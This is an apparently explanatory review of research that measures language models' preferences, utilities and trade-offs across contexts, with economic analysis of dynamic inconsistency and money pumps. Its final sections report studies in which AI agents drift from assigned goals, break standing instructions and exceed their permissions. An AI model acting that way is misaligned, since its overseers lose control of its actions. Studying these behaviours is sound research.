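Willingness to pay becomes unreliable when the slope for price is close to zero. When the prompt said that a company was paying for everything, Gemini's willingness to pay for club access rose to HK$92,562, and its figures for all six attributes rose by factors of 26 to 131, most likely because price had almost stopped affecting its choices. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini always took the cheaper room, so the slope for price has no finite estimate. In both cases, reporting the choices and slopes is more informative than reporting willingness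 to pay.

Reusens and colleagues ran their main tests at a temperature of 0, where a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The "noise" in their equation is therefore mostly unexplained variation between pairs of rooms. If a new context made a model's answers depend on something missing from the equation, all the measured slopes could shrink together even though the answers were no more random.

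### Estimating errors along with preferences

Repeating the same question helps to separate real randomness from a poor fit. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, did this with three models playing games against a scripted partner. The games set a player's own earnings against the partner's earnings, equality and an environmental outcome. For each model and set of instructions, they ran 100 of the 500 scenarios in each game ten times and the rest once. Leaving out the part that deals with planning ahead, their choice rule is

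P(a) = (1 − ε) × softmax(β × value of a + b if a repeats the last action) + ε / (number of actions)

Here β is the precision (or scale), b is a constant that favours repetition when positive, and ε is the chance of a lapse in which the model picks at random. The weights on money, equality and the environment determine each action's value. Abels and colleagues make the sizes of these weights add up to 1, because otherwise their overall scale would be confounded with β.

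Lapses and low precision both make choices noisier, but they affect different choices. If an agent lapses 10% of the time and then picks at random between two options, it can't choose either option more than 95% of the time, however much better that option is. Low precision matters most when the options are close in value. An experimenter who offers only close options would have trouble telling lapses from low precision.

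Some differences between settings remained after Abels and colleagues allowed for errors. They also gave the models 15 tests of preferences, ten established and five new. The models valued the partner's earnings about as much as their own in these tests, but gave those earnings almost no weight in the games. Poor planning can't fully explain this difference, because predictions based on the tests were also wrong in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for. But the game prompts disclosed the rule that the partner followed, and the models may have given less weight to money that went to a script.

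Estimating everything together also can't separate the weights on different values in scenarios where those values favour the same action. When models were told to care only about the environment, their estimated weight on it averaged 0.99 in a game about avoiding a shared loss, but only 0.42 in a game about using a shared resource. In the second game, taking less from the resource can raise a player's own earnings as well as protect the environment, so a model that puts weight only on the environment may often make the same choice as one that puts weight only on money.

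## How stable are the trade-offs of language models across contexts?

Experiments on hotel rooms or shared earnings measure only a few trade-offs at a time, so they can't show whether a model has one ranking of everything it might care about, or whether that ranking stays the same when the task changes. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for such a ranking in 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model many pairs and asked which state of the world it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked most questions ten times and showed the outcomes in both orders.

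They then fitted a random-utility model that goes back to L. L. Thurstone in 1927. Unlike the random utilities behind softmax, each outcome's utility follows a bell curve with its own average μ and variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z.

The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models. Preference cycles became rarer with scale, and made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. The utilities carried over only partly to open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60%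 of the time.

### What the fit counts as noise

The fit treats every inconsistency as a product of the random draws. Suppose a system always picks draft A in consultations and draft B in condolence messages. If an analyst mixes equal numbers of the two requests, each draft wins half the time, and the fit gives both the same utility. The fit would be the same for a system that tossed a coin every time, so a complete reversal of the weights between the two contexts can look like indifference.

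Mazeika and colleagues defend this treatment for one kind of inconsistency. When two outcomes were close, GPT-4o often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered "B". They interpret this as expressing indifference when the prompt forces a choice. Averaging over both orders made the utilities much better at predicting held-out choices, which supports their interpretation. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) refitted such utilities and reports a gap between them and the models' behaviour. It similarly counts an unusable answer as half a vote for each option.

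In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether a single ranking plus noise can explain language models' choices. They had seven open-weight models compare jokes, people whom a runaway car might kill, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model has one ranking and the noise is the same for every item, then whenever it usually picks i over j and j over k, it must pick i over k at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule by more than chance would explain in nearly all cases, even with the wording and order held fixed.

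This is evidence against a model with equal noise for every outcome, but the model fitted in *Utility Engineering* lets the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 1.1, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The first beats the second 51% of the time and the second beats the third 92% of the time, but the first beats the third only 64% of the time. A single noisy ranking can therefore break the rule.

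A fixed utility function can't produce a cycle of majority choices. Chawla and colleagues show one from GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Fifty items form 19,600 triples, so a few cycles could appear by chance.

They also fitted mixtures, in which the model picks one of several rankings at random and then chooses by it. A mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. But a single ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks, including the moral one. OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of almost five rankings to compare city populations. Cities have only one correct order by population, so extra rankings needn't reflect competing values.

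### From utilities to exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates between outcomes. For each good X, such as lives saved in one country, they fitted the curve

U_X(N) = a_X × ln(N) + b_X

where N is the number of units. They then asked how many units of one good have the same utility as a given number of another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

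Such a rate depends on how strongly the number of lives affects the model's choices, as well as on which country it favours. Suppose the curves for two countries have the same slope, a, and the first curve is 0.46 higher. With a slope of 0.2, one life in the first country is worth exp(0.46/0.2), or about 10, in the second. With a slope of 1, it is worth about 1.6. If the difference between the two random utilities has a standard deviation of 1, the model picks the first country 68% of the time at either slope when the numbers of lives are equal. A rate of ten to one could therefore come from a mild preference for one country in a model whose choices depend little on the number of lives.

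*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison with the same countries. When GPT-4o had to choose, it showed a pattern similar to the original one. When it could give a neutral answer, its answers consistently treated lives in all the countries as equal. A mild leaning would explain both results, because it would show only when the model had to choose. But the neutral answers may only be what the model has learned to say about such questions, so they don't prove that it values the lives equally.

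*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether one utility function measured in dollars could reproduce models' average numerical judgments. It notes that even a positive result would apply only to the items and prompts tested. The same limit applies to the fitted utilities.

Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with questions that were translated into six other languages, punctuated differently, reworded or placed after unrelated software-engineering material. Each model's utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations, but none of the variations made the choice part of a different task.

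### The same questions in five settings

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked each question either within a request to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or on its own. A line before the options named the task, and a line after them told the model to reason within it and state its choice. The models could write up to 768 tokens before choosing. In two experiments, five models made over 1.2 million choices.

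One experiment used 50 outcomes in six groups: human lives, money, animals, AI gaining resources or powers, the model's own preservation, and world events. Each model made 122,500 choices, comparing all 1,225 pairs ten times in each order in each of the five settings. Trhlik and colleagues fitted separate utilities for each setting.

The overall order hardly changed between settings. The average rank correlation between two settings was 0.96, and the average change in rank was 2.5 places out of 50. Yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly in at least one of the ten comparisons between settings, and 21.9% of the individual comparisons were significant. The correlation can stay high despite these changes because the list includes extremes, such as nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which stay near the ends even when the outcomes between them move.

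| Model | Average change in rank | Significant comparisons | Outcomes with at least one significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7 | 12.0% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 17.4% | 60% |
| Qwen3 30B | 3.0 | 29.4% | 70% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.9 | 17.6% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 33.0% | 70% |

Trhlik and colleagues call Claude the most context-sensitive model and the small Llama the least, but outcomes moved about as far in both. The difference in statistical significance probably arises because the small Llama answers less consistently, and a shift must be larger to reach significance when answers are noisier.

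Some of the movement looks like a change of weights. In Llama 3.3 70B, the outcomes about the model's own preservation stayed in the same order relative to each other in every setting, but moved by an average of 2.5 places in the full list. A change in the weight on self-preservation could cause this, but so could a constant added to the whole group. Measuring slopes and constants can distinguish the two, but these comparisons can't. In Qwen3 30B, the correlation between two settings' rankings of the human-life outcomes fell as low as 0.42. A change in a single positive weight on human life wouldn't explain this, because it would keep those outcomes in the same order.

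The changes affect choices that matter for safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video blog script, and for none in the other three settings.

### Is it more than a change of wording?

In the other experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were subjective, such as "vibes", and the other two were democracy and life expectancy. Trhlik and colleagues used this experiment to compare the effect of the setting with the effects of paraphrase and temperature in Llama 3.3 70B.

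| What changed | Significant shifts in choices |
|---|---|
| The setting | 22 of 60 comparisons (37%) |
| The wording, within a setting | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| The temperature, within a setting | 8 of 150 (5%) |

The result for temperature is about what chance alone would produce. The setting mattered even more when the models had to answer without reasoning, with significant shifts in 41 of 60 comparisons. The written reasoning therefore did not create the effect.

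The shifts also followed a regional pattern. When the prompt gave no setting, the large Llama ranked countries in the Global South an average of 2.7 places below those in the Global North on the subjective traits. In the video blog script, the gap was only 0.7 places. Rewording the prompts changed the gap by at most about 0.3 places in any setting. For democracy and life expectancy, which leave less room for taste, the gap was 7.5 places in all five settings, the largest possible with seven northern and eight southern countries.

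### What changed by a factor of 2.47?

Trhlik and colleagues report that, for the median pair of the 50 outcomes, the exchange rate varied by a factor of 2.47 across five settings. They set the utility of "no change" to zero in each setting, then divided one outcome's utility by the other's and ignored the sign. For each pair, they then divided the largest of the five ratios by the smallest.

These ratios compare utilities, whereas the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering* compare numbers of lives. An outcome with twice the utility of another is twice as far from "no change" on the fitted scale, but it isn't worth twice as many lives when utility is logarithmic in the number of lives. A change of 2.47 in the ratio of utilities therefore doesn't mean that the number of lives the model would trade changes by 2.47.

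The ratios are also unstable when a utility is near zero. Raising an outcome's utility by 0.2 triples its ratio to a fixed utility if it starts at 0.1, but increases the ratio by only 10% if it starts at 2. This probably explains the most extreme results, such as those for Mistral Small 4, where the largest ratio was at least 155 times the smallest for one in twenty pairs of outcomes.

The median is less exposed to extreme pairs, but the zero point can affect every ratio at once. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 2 and 1. In another setting, "no change" becomes more attractive by 0.5 and nothing else moves. Resetting "no change" to zero turns the utilities into 1.5 and 0.5, so their ratio rises from 2 to 3, although the model's preferences between the two outcomes are the same as before. Comparing differences would avoid this problem:

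(μ(A) − μ(B)) / (μ(C) − μ(D))

The zero point cancels, and so does a common scale.

The gap between the largest and smallest ratios tends to grow as an experimenter adds settings, and the typical change between two settings was smaller, at 1.55. The controls for paraphrase and temperature come from the country experiment, so they don't show how much these ratios would change if only the wording were different.

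Instability near zero probably doesn't explain all of the variation. Trhlik and colleagues also compared human lives with receiving $1 million or $100 million, which presumably have utilities well above zero, and the ratio still changed by a median factor of 1.89. The rank changes don't depend on a zero point, so they are better evidence than the 2.47 figure that the setting matters.

### Different values or different guesses about the user?

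A model's fitted utilities may change even if its values don't. A user who wants a Reddit post may expect different opinions than one who wants a school essay, and in the video blog script the model writes as the user. A model whose only aim is to give users what they want could answer differently in each case. In the framing experiment about a vote, a model's expectations of other voters could also change its answer without changing its values. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate changes in preferences from changes in what the model infers about the user's expectations.

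In all five settings, an experimenter could tell the model that the user has no opinion and will act on the model's choice. If the differences between settings mostly disappeared, the model's guesses about the user would be the better explanation. Any differences that remained would weaken that explanation, provided the model believed the statement.

Under either explanation, no fixed utility function over the 50 outcomes fits the rankings, because the rankings changed between settings while the descriptions of the outcomes stayed the same. Counting the setting as part of each outcome would make a fixed utility function possible, but the same method would work for any policy.

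Asking the question with no setting doesn't reveal a neutral set of values either. In the utility experiment, the bare question gave the second most unusual rankings, after Reddit. The models reasoned about it in a formal, hedged way, much as they did in school essays. In the country experiment, all five models favoured the Global North more under the bare question than on average across settings. Utilities from bare questions therefore describe the models in only one setting, and an unusual one, because people usually give a model a task.

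Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing, gives some further evidence. Trhlik and colleagues summarise it as showing that preferences between pairs of options changed substantially depending on who asked and how. They note that this test covered one family of models and a narrow scenario about welfare.

### Longer answers and more scenarios

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) gave models from five families 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should disclose their health status, and varied the length of the answer. In the short version, the model chose an action, and Nair and Wang used its choices to estimate how strongly it preferred each of 301 values. In the long version, the model gave 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values it preferred most. Values that tended to appear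 earlier scored higher.

The scores from short and long answers correlated only weakly. Scores from 10 and 20 arguments also agreed more with each other than with scores from five. Alignment training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, made the short and long answers only modestly more consistent.

This comparison changes both the length of the answers and the way values are measured. A model may start with the argument that is easiest to explain rather than the one that would decide its choice. With 301 values and 1,360 dilemmas, some values may also appear too rarely for either method to score them accurately, which would lower the correlation even if the model's weights never changed. The disagreement between long answers of different lengths is harder to dismiss, because Nair and Wang scored them all the same way.

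Other evidence suggests that a model's answers vary around a stable centre. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models across 625 scenarios and placed the answers on the same ten value scales as survey responses from about 95,000 people. Individual answers could swing between opposing views, but each model's answers clustered around a centre. For 11 of 21 representative models, the answers varied less than those of people within any one country. Zhang and colleagues attribute the swings to the combined effects of the model's parameters, its reasoning and the prompt.

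A model's average weights can stay stable even when its weights differ between scenarios. If the writing system handled equal numbers of consultations and condolence messages every month, its average weights on honesty and kindness would always be 0.5 each, but the system would never use those weights to choose a draft.

### Where the two accounts agree

A model's utilities can be coherent within each setting, and become more coherent with scale, even if they differ between settings. Mazeika and colleagues' main finding is therefore compatible with the rank changes that Trhlik and colleagues found. Both studies also found a stable broad order, in which saving lives ranks above receiving money, which ranks above owing it.

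They conflict over whether a model's finer rankings and exchange rates hold across settings or are specific to each one. Trhlik and colleagues have the better evidence on this point, because the earlier robustness checks never changed the task. Their suggestion that each setting may activate a distinct "judgement system" goes beyond what the rank changes show, since changes in a few weights might explain many of them.

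The data are public, so researchers can test this. Not counting parameters for the size of the noise, one utility function for all five settings needs 49 numbers, with "no change" fixed at zero, and five separate functions need 245. The additive model needs 73 if each of the six groups of outcomes corresponds to one internal value. Each outcome then has a fixed score, and each setting multiplies that score by its own weight for the outcome's group. That makes 49 scores and, with one setting as the baseline, 24 weights. The additive model could reproduce the steady order of the preservation outcomes in the large Llama, but with positive weights it could not reproduce the reshuffled human-life outcomes in Qwen. Testing all three preference models on choices not used to fit them would show how often each pattern occurs.

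## What goes wrong when the weights shift between decisions?

A language model that ranks some outcomes differently in a school essay than in a video script loses nothing if the two tasks are unrelated. But an agent can end up worse off when it makes a plan under one set of weights and has to carry it out under another.

### Plans that don't last

Suppose again that the writing system puts draft A for the widow in its outbox in the morning and replaces it with B in the evening, only because its weights on honesty and kindness have moved from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6). Economists call this dynamic inconsistency, because the system departs from its own earlier plan although it has learned nothing unforeseen. (Except where softmax comes in, the system in this section always takes the option with the higher score.)

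The classic version of the problem, from Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), has a consumer with a fixed stock to use up over several years, who weights the enjoyment of each year by how far off it is. As time passes, each remaining year gets closer, so its weight changes. Strotz proved that a consumer who keeps reconsidering will stick to the original plan only if the weights on the remaining years keep the same ratios to each other, which requires each extra year of delay to reduce the weight by the same factor. This is the condition of proportional weights again, applied to years instead of honesty and kindness. Strotz supposed that most people are born with weights that favour the near future more than such constant discounting does, which is why they resolve to start saving next month instead of now.

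A naive planner makes the best plan by its present weights and doesn't expect to abandon it. A sophisticated planner predicts that its weights will change. It can bind itself, as Strotz did by taking his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used. Or it can choose the best of the plans it will actually carry out, which Strotz called consistent planning. The philosopher Edward McClennen later defended resolute planning, in which an agent carries out its plan even when its later weights favour something else.

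### A money pump

A trader could profit from the naive planner. Suppose draft B starts in the outbox and the trader charges 0.1 points per swap, which counts as a loss under either set of weights. In the morning the system pays to swap B for A, which is worth 0.4 more to it. In the evening it pays to get B back. It ends the day with B again and 0.2 points fewer. If the note has to wait ten days, the fees come to 2 points. This is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one although together they leave it worse off.

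| Planner | Morning offer of A | Evening offer of B | Ends the day with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pays | Pays | B, 0.2 points poorer |
| Sophisticated | Refuses, because it would swap back | Already has B | B, no fees |
| Resolute | Pays | Refuses, because it planned to keep A | A, 0.1 points poorer |

The money pump works only if someone controls the order of the contexts, or at least knows which one the agent is in. A trader who offered B in the morning and A in the evening would sell nothing. The pump also fails if the agent foresees the shift or sticks to a plan.

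The loss is harder to see in a softmax policy. If the trader always offers the draft that isn't in the outbox, a softmax system with these alternating weights accepts 49% of the offers in the long run, but one with constant weights of (0.6, 0.4) still accepts 46%, because its choices are so noisy that it often pays for the draft it likes less. The shift does much more damage when the system chooses more decisively. If all the weights were ten times larger, including the one on the fee, the figures would be 91% and 1%.

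Foresight can also leave a system worse off. Suppose A is in the outbox in the morning. A sophisticated system predicts that in the evening it will give up 0.1 points to switch to B, which by its morning weights leaves it with 1.7 points instead of 2.2. It would therefore give up as much as 0.5 points to lock the outbox. If the lock takes 0.2 points, the system ends the day with A and 0.2 fewer points. Under both sets of weights, that is worse than keeping A without giving up any points, as a resolute system would.

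Each of the naive system's trades was an improvement by the weights it had at the time, but the series can still count as a loss. The system dislikes paying fees both in the morning and in the evening, so it has at least one lasting concern that the trades served badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* is mainly about agents that have some large, lasting concerns and serve them badly through a series of choices. An agent too fragmented to have any such concerns may be unable to avoid inconsistency.

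### Shifts that do no harm

As with state-dependent utility, changing weights upset no plan if the agent judges each context by the weights that belong to it.

Suppose the system is writing to the physician today, with weights of (0.6, 0.4), and will write to the widow tomorrow, with weights of (0.4, 0.6). A user asks it to choose the widow's note now. If it applies the widow's weights, it picks B by 2.2 to 1.8. If it applies today's weights to everything, it picks A by the same margin. If the choice waited until tomorrow, it would pick B in either case. An investigator who only watches what the system does for each reader therefore can't tell whether its shifts are harmless, and has to ask it in one context for a decision about the other.

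Only a system that judges its future choices by its current weights has a reason to constrain them. It would give up as much as 0.4 points to make sure the widow gets A. Strotz's paper opens with Odysseus, who tells his crew to tie him up and tighten the ropes if he begs for release. To constrain its later choices, an AI agent that keeps a memory file might only have to leave an instruction there for its next task.

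The two kinds of system also place different values on keeping their options open. Suppose the physician and the widow are equally likely to read tomorrow's note, and the system can either choose a draft now or wait until it knows the reader. As in the earlier example of the file, a system that uses each reader's own weights gains 0.2 by matching the draft to the reader, so it would give up as much as 0.2 in value to wait. A system that uses today's weights throughout values choosing A now at 2.2 and waiting at only 2, so it would give up as much as 0.2 to avoid waiting.

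An agent may want both to bind its future choices and to keep them open. Strotz thought that people bind themselves less than his theory suggests because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their choices open.

### When constant weights cause the trouble

Constant weights don't guarantee consistency either. Suppose an agent has two equally weighted values that count the same rewards but discount delayed rewards at different rates. One multiplies a reward's worth by 0.9 for each period of delay, and the other by 0.5. The agent can choose a reward of 10 in one period or 14 in two.

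| When the agent chooses | Weights (patient, impatient) | Worth of the 10 | Worth of the 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | (0.5, 0.5) | 7.0 | 7.42 |
| One period later | (0.5, 0.5) | 10 | 9.8 |
| One period later | (0.64, 0.36) | 10 | 10.6 |

With equal weights throughout, the agent plans to wait for the 14 and then takes the 10. The 14 always scores higher on the patient value and lower on the impatient one, but the sizes of these differences change. When the agent makes the plan, the 14 scores 2.34 higher on the patient value and 1.5 lower on the impatient one, so it plans to wait. A period later, the 14 would score 2.6 higher on the patient value and 3 lower on the impatient one, so the agent takes the 10.

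Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that a group is always more impatient about near rewards than about distant ones if it gives fixed positive weights to members who share a utility function but have different discount factors. They apply the result to households, committees and the several motives within one person. If the discount factors δ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the weight on a reward t periods away is the average of δ^t, which is 1/(1 + t). This is hyperbolic discounting, a common description of human impatience. A person could therefore look inconsistent even if each of their motives were consistent.

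The published article, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), extends the claim beyond weighted sums. When discount factors differ, every efficient method of combining the parties' utility functions is time-inconsistent unless one party dictates the choice. In the 2011 version's laboratory experiments, participants chose streams of payments for other people whose discount factors differed. About three quarters of the participants showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

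Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the impossibility depends on a hidden assumption. Jackson and Yariv require the group to evaluate the future in the same way at every date. If the weights may depend on the date, a group can keep to its plan by multiplying each party's weight by that party's discount factor after every period:

weight of i after t periods = w_i × δ_i^t / (sum over all parties j of w_j × δ_j^t)

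In the example, 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.5 rescale to 0.64 and 0.36, and with these weights the agent waits for the 14. Millner and Heal prove that for weighted sums of this kind, this is the only way of changing the weights that ensures the agent keeps every plan.

With these changing weights, the agent behaves as if it always gave both values equal weight but measured every reward from the start of the plan. It therefore has one fixed utility function over dated rewards, unlike the agent that returns to equal weights each period.

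The repair gives the patient value more and more of the weight, 76% after two periods and 99.7% after ten. Millner and Heal give an example that makes this seem fair. Twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner gives each of them half. Ada is impatient and spends her share much faster. If the planner weighted the sisters equally again ten years later, the planner would want to give Ada some of Bertha's money, although Ada has already had her half.

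The argument is weaker for values inside an agent, because it isn't clear when the plan began. The agent also has to remember the starting date. A language model that began every conversation with equal weights would make the plan with the 14 in one conversation and take the 10 in the next.

### Weights that follow predictions

Parties may also want the weights to change because they disagree about the facts. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) imagines that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each would then expect 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from an even split.

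A robot that maximises a sum with constant weights can't carry out this agreement. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, it splits the cake whatever the colour. Above 2/3 it gives Alice everything, and below 1/3 it gives Bob everything. To honour the agreement, the robot has to change the weights when it sees the colour:

new weight of i is proportional to old weight of i × the probability i gave to what the robot observed

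If the weights start out equal and the cake looks red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, and splitting it scores 20. Critch proves that every efficient policy follows this rule from some pair of starting weights, with each party's prospects calculated from that party's own beliefs. A policy is efficient if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other. When the parties share the same beliefs, the weights never change. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a later treatment of the same problem, also recovers Harsanyi's constant weighted sum in that case.

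The robot's weights change by a rule that both owners accepted at the start, so it never departs from its plan. But the policy is efficient only according to the owners' beliefs, which can't both be right. If the true chance of red is p, Alice should expect 30p and Bob 30(1 − p), for a total of 30, while splitting the cake gives a total of 40. The bet therefore loses them 10 between them, even though each expects to gain 7 from it.

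Critch also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A policy that ignores Bob completely can be efficient, so efficiency alone doesn't determine the starting weights, and the owners would still have to bargain over them.

For the values inside one agent, the result matters only if each value comes with its own predictions. A reflex has no predictions, and honesty and kindness in the writing system presumably rely on the same beliefs about the widow. But Critch suggests that a person could be a mixture of outlooks, each with its own beliefs and goals. Moving weight to the outlook that predicts better might then feel to that person like finding the answer to a moral question.

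### Do losses push agents towards fixed weights?

Writers on AI often argue that capable agents will come to maximise a single utility function, because agents that don't will waste resources. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives the most developed defence of the underlying idea in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He argues that violating any of the requirements of expected utility theory exposes an agent to a money pump, and he constructs pumps that work even on agents that look ahead. He also rejects resolute planning, because he thinks the rational choice at any point depends only on what can still happen from there. On that view, the plan the system made in the morning gives it no reason to refuse the evening's offer.

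In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley replied to the argument about AI. The theorems its defenders cite, such as Savage's, describe agents that satisfy certain axioms. They don't imply that an agent that breaks the axioms will choose a strategy worse for it than another it could have chosen. Money-pump arguments are meant to show this, but they need further assumptions about how the agent behaves over a series of choices. Thornley's main example is an agent that has no preference between some of its options. It can avoid money pumps by never choosing an option it considers worse than one it turned down earlier.

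The writing system could use the same rule if it counted one result as worse than another only when both sets of weights agree. It might still give up points to switch from B to A in the morning. Switching back in the evening would leave it with B and 0.2 fewer points than if it had kept B all along. That is worse by both sets of weights, so the system refuses, provided it remembers that it could have kept B. It never gives up points just to end up back where it started, even though it still has no single exchange rate between honesty and kindness.

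Thornley is right that avoiding the pump doesn't require a fixed utility function. Whether training produces one anyway is an empirical question that depends on which repair is easiest to learn. A constant bonus of more than 0.3 for whichever draft is already in the outbox would stop every swap in the example without changing the weights. It would also block some swaps that were worth making, so training on varied tasks might favour a better repair.

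Shard theorists expect some of the pressure to come from the agent itself, when it reflects and notices that all its shards would do better under a common policy. In the example, any policy that avoids the round trip saves the fees, so the compromise could be to send A to physicians and B to widows, and to settle each choice once. Pressure to avoid waste is therefore a reason to expect consistent plans, but only a weak reason to expect constant weights.

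### Goal drift in language-model agents

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how well four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, keep to a goal over a long task. Each model managed a simulated stock portfolio and was told either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. It then received news stories and emails pressing for the other goal. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget that goes to stocks serving the assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

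When the prompt simply stated the goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Telling the models to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift significantly, and the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

Later models resist this pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation to test models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All except the older GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. When these models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without a thinking mode continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

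In a harder version, the instructions were to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then maximise profits, and the new model took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after the change. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the green stocks they had taken over. A lower weight on profit should have affected the new money too, so the pattern looks more like a fixed bias towards keeping existing holdings, or a misunderstanding of the task. In the simpler takeover test, GPT-5-mini stopped drifting once it was told in the prompt that the budget included stocks it already held.

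Menon and colleagues also rewrote the system prompt partway through a run, changing the goal from making profits to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Almost every run followed one goal completely, but the models may still be weighing both. If each extra dollar in a stock counts as much as the last, an agent that maximises a weighted sum also puts its whole budget towards one goal, and a slight change of weights can move all of it to the other.

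Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested conflicts between values more directly in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave three models 12 programming tasks in random order, with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. In some runs, comments in the code argued for the opposite value. When the instruction favoured efficiency over security and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini broke the instruction more and more often, and by the ninth task it did so in all ten runs. It showed no such drift when the instruction favoured security and the comments argued for efficiency. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted from privacy towards usefulness.

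This fits a model whose trained weight on security gradually outweighs an instruction. But the comments also make factual claims, such as one warning that outside auditors had called the use of unanonymised data a critical problem. An agent with fixed weights might break its instruction because it believed the warning, and become more convinced as it read more comments. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could give one group of agents a comment before every task and another group the same comments all at once before the last task. If only the number of warnings mattered, both groups should break the instruction equally often on the last task.

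An agent can also fail while its weights and its beliefs about the world stay the same. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes commitment drift, in which the goal is missing from the agent's later context, from binding drift, in which the goal is still there but the model loses track of what the goal refers to. The writing system might lose the widow's request for a gentle note, or apply it to another patient's family, and fixing its weights would prevent neither mistake.

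Some departures recur too reliably to be noise. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran each task four times and checked whether agents exceeded their permissions. Three models did so in more than half of their runs. On tasks where one of these models overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83% to 86% of runs. If a model overstepped at random in 60% of all runs, this figure would be only 62%, so chance could explain the result only if the models' overall rates were above 80%. A developer can find such departures by repeating tasks before deployment, but an attacker can find them the same way and then choose the tasks that trigger them.
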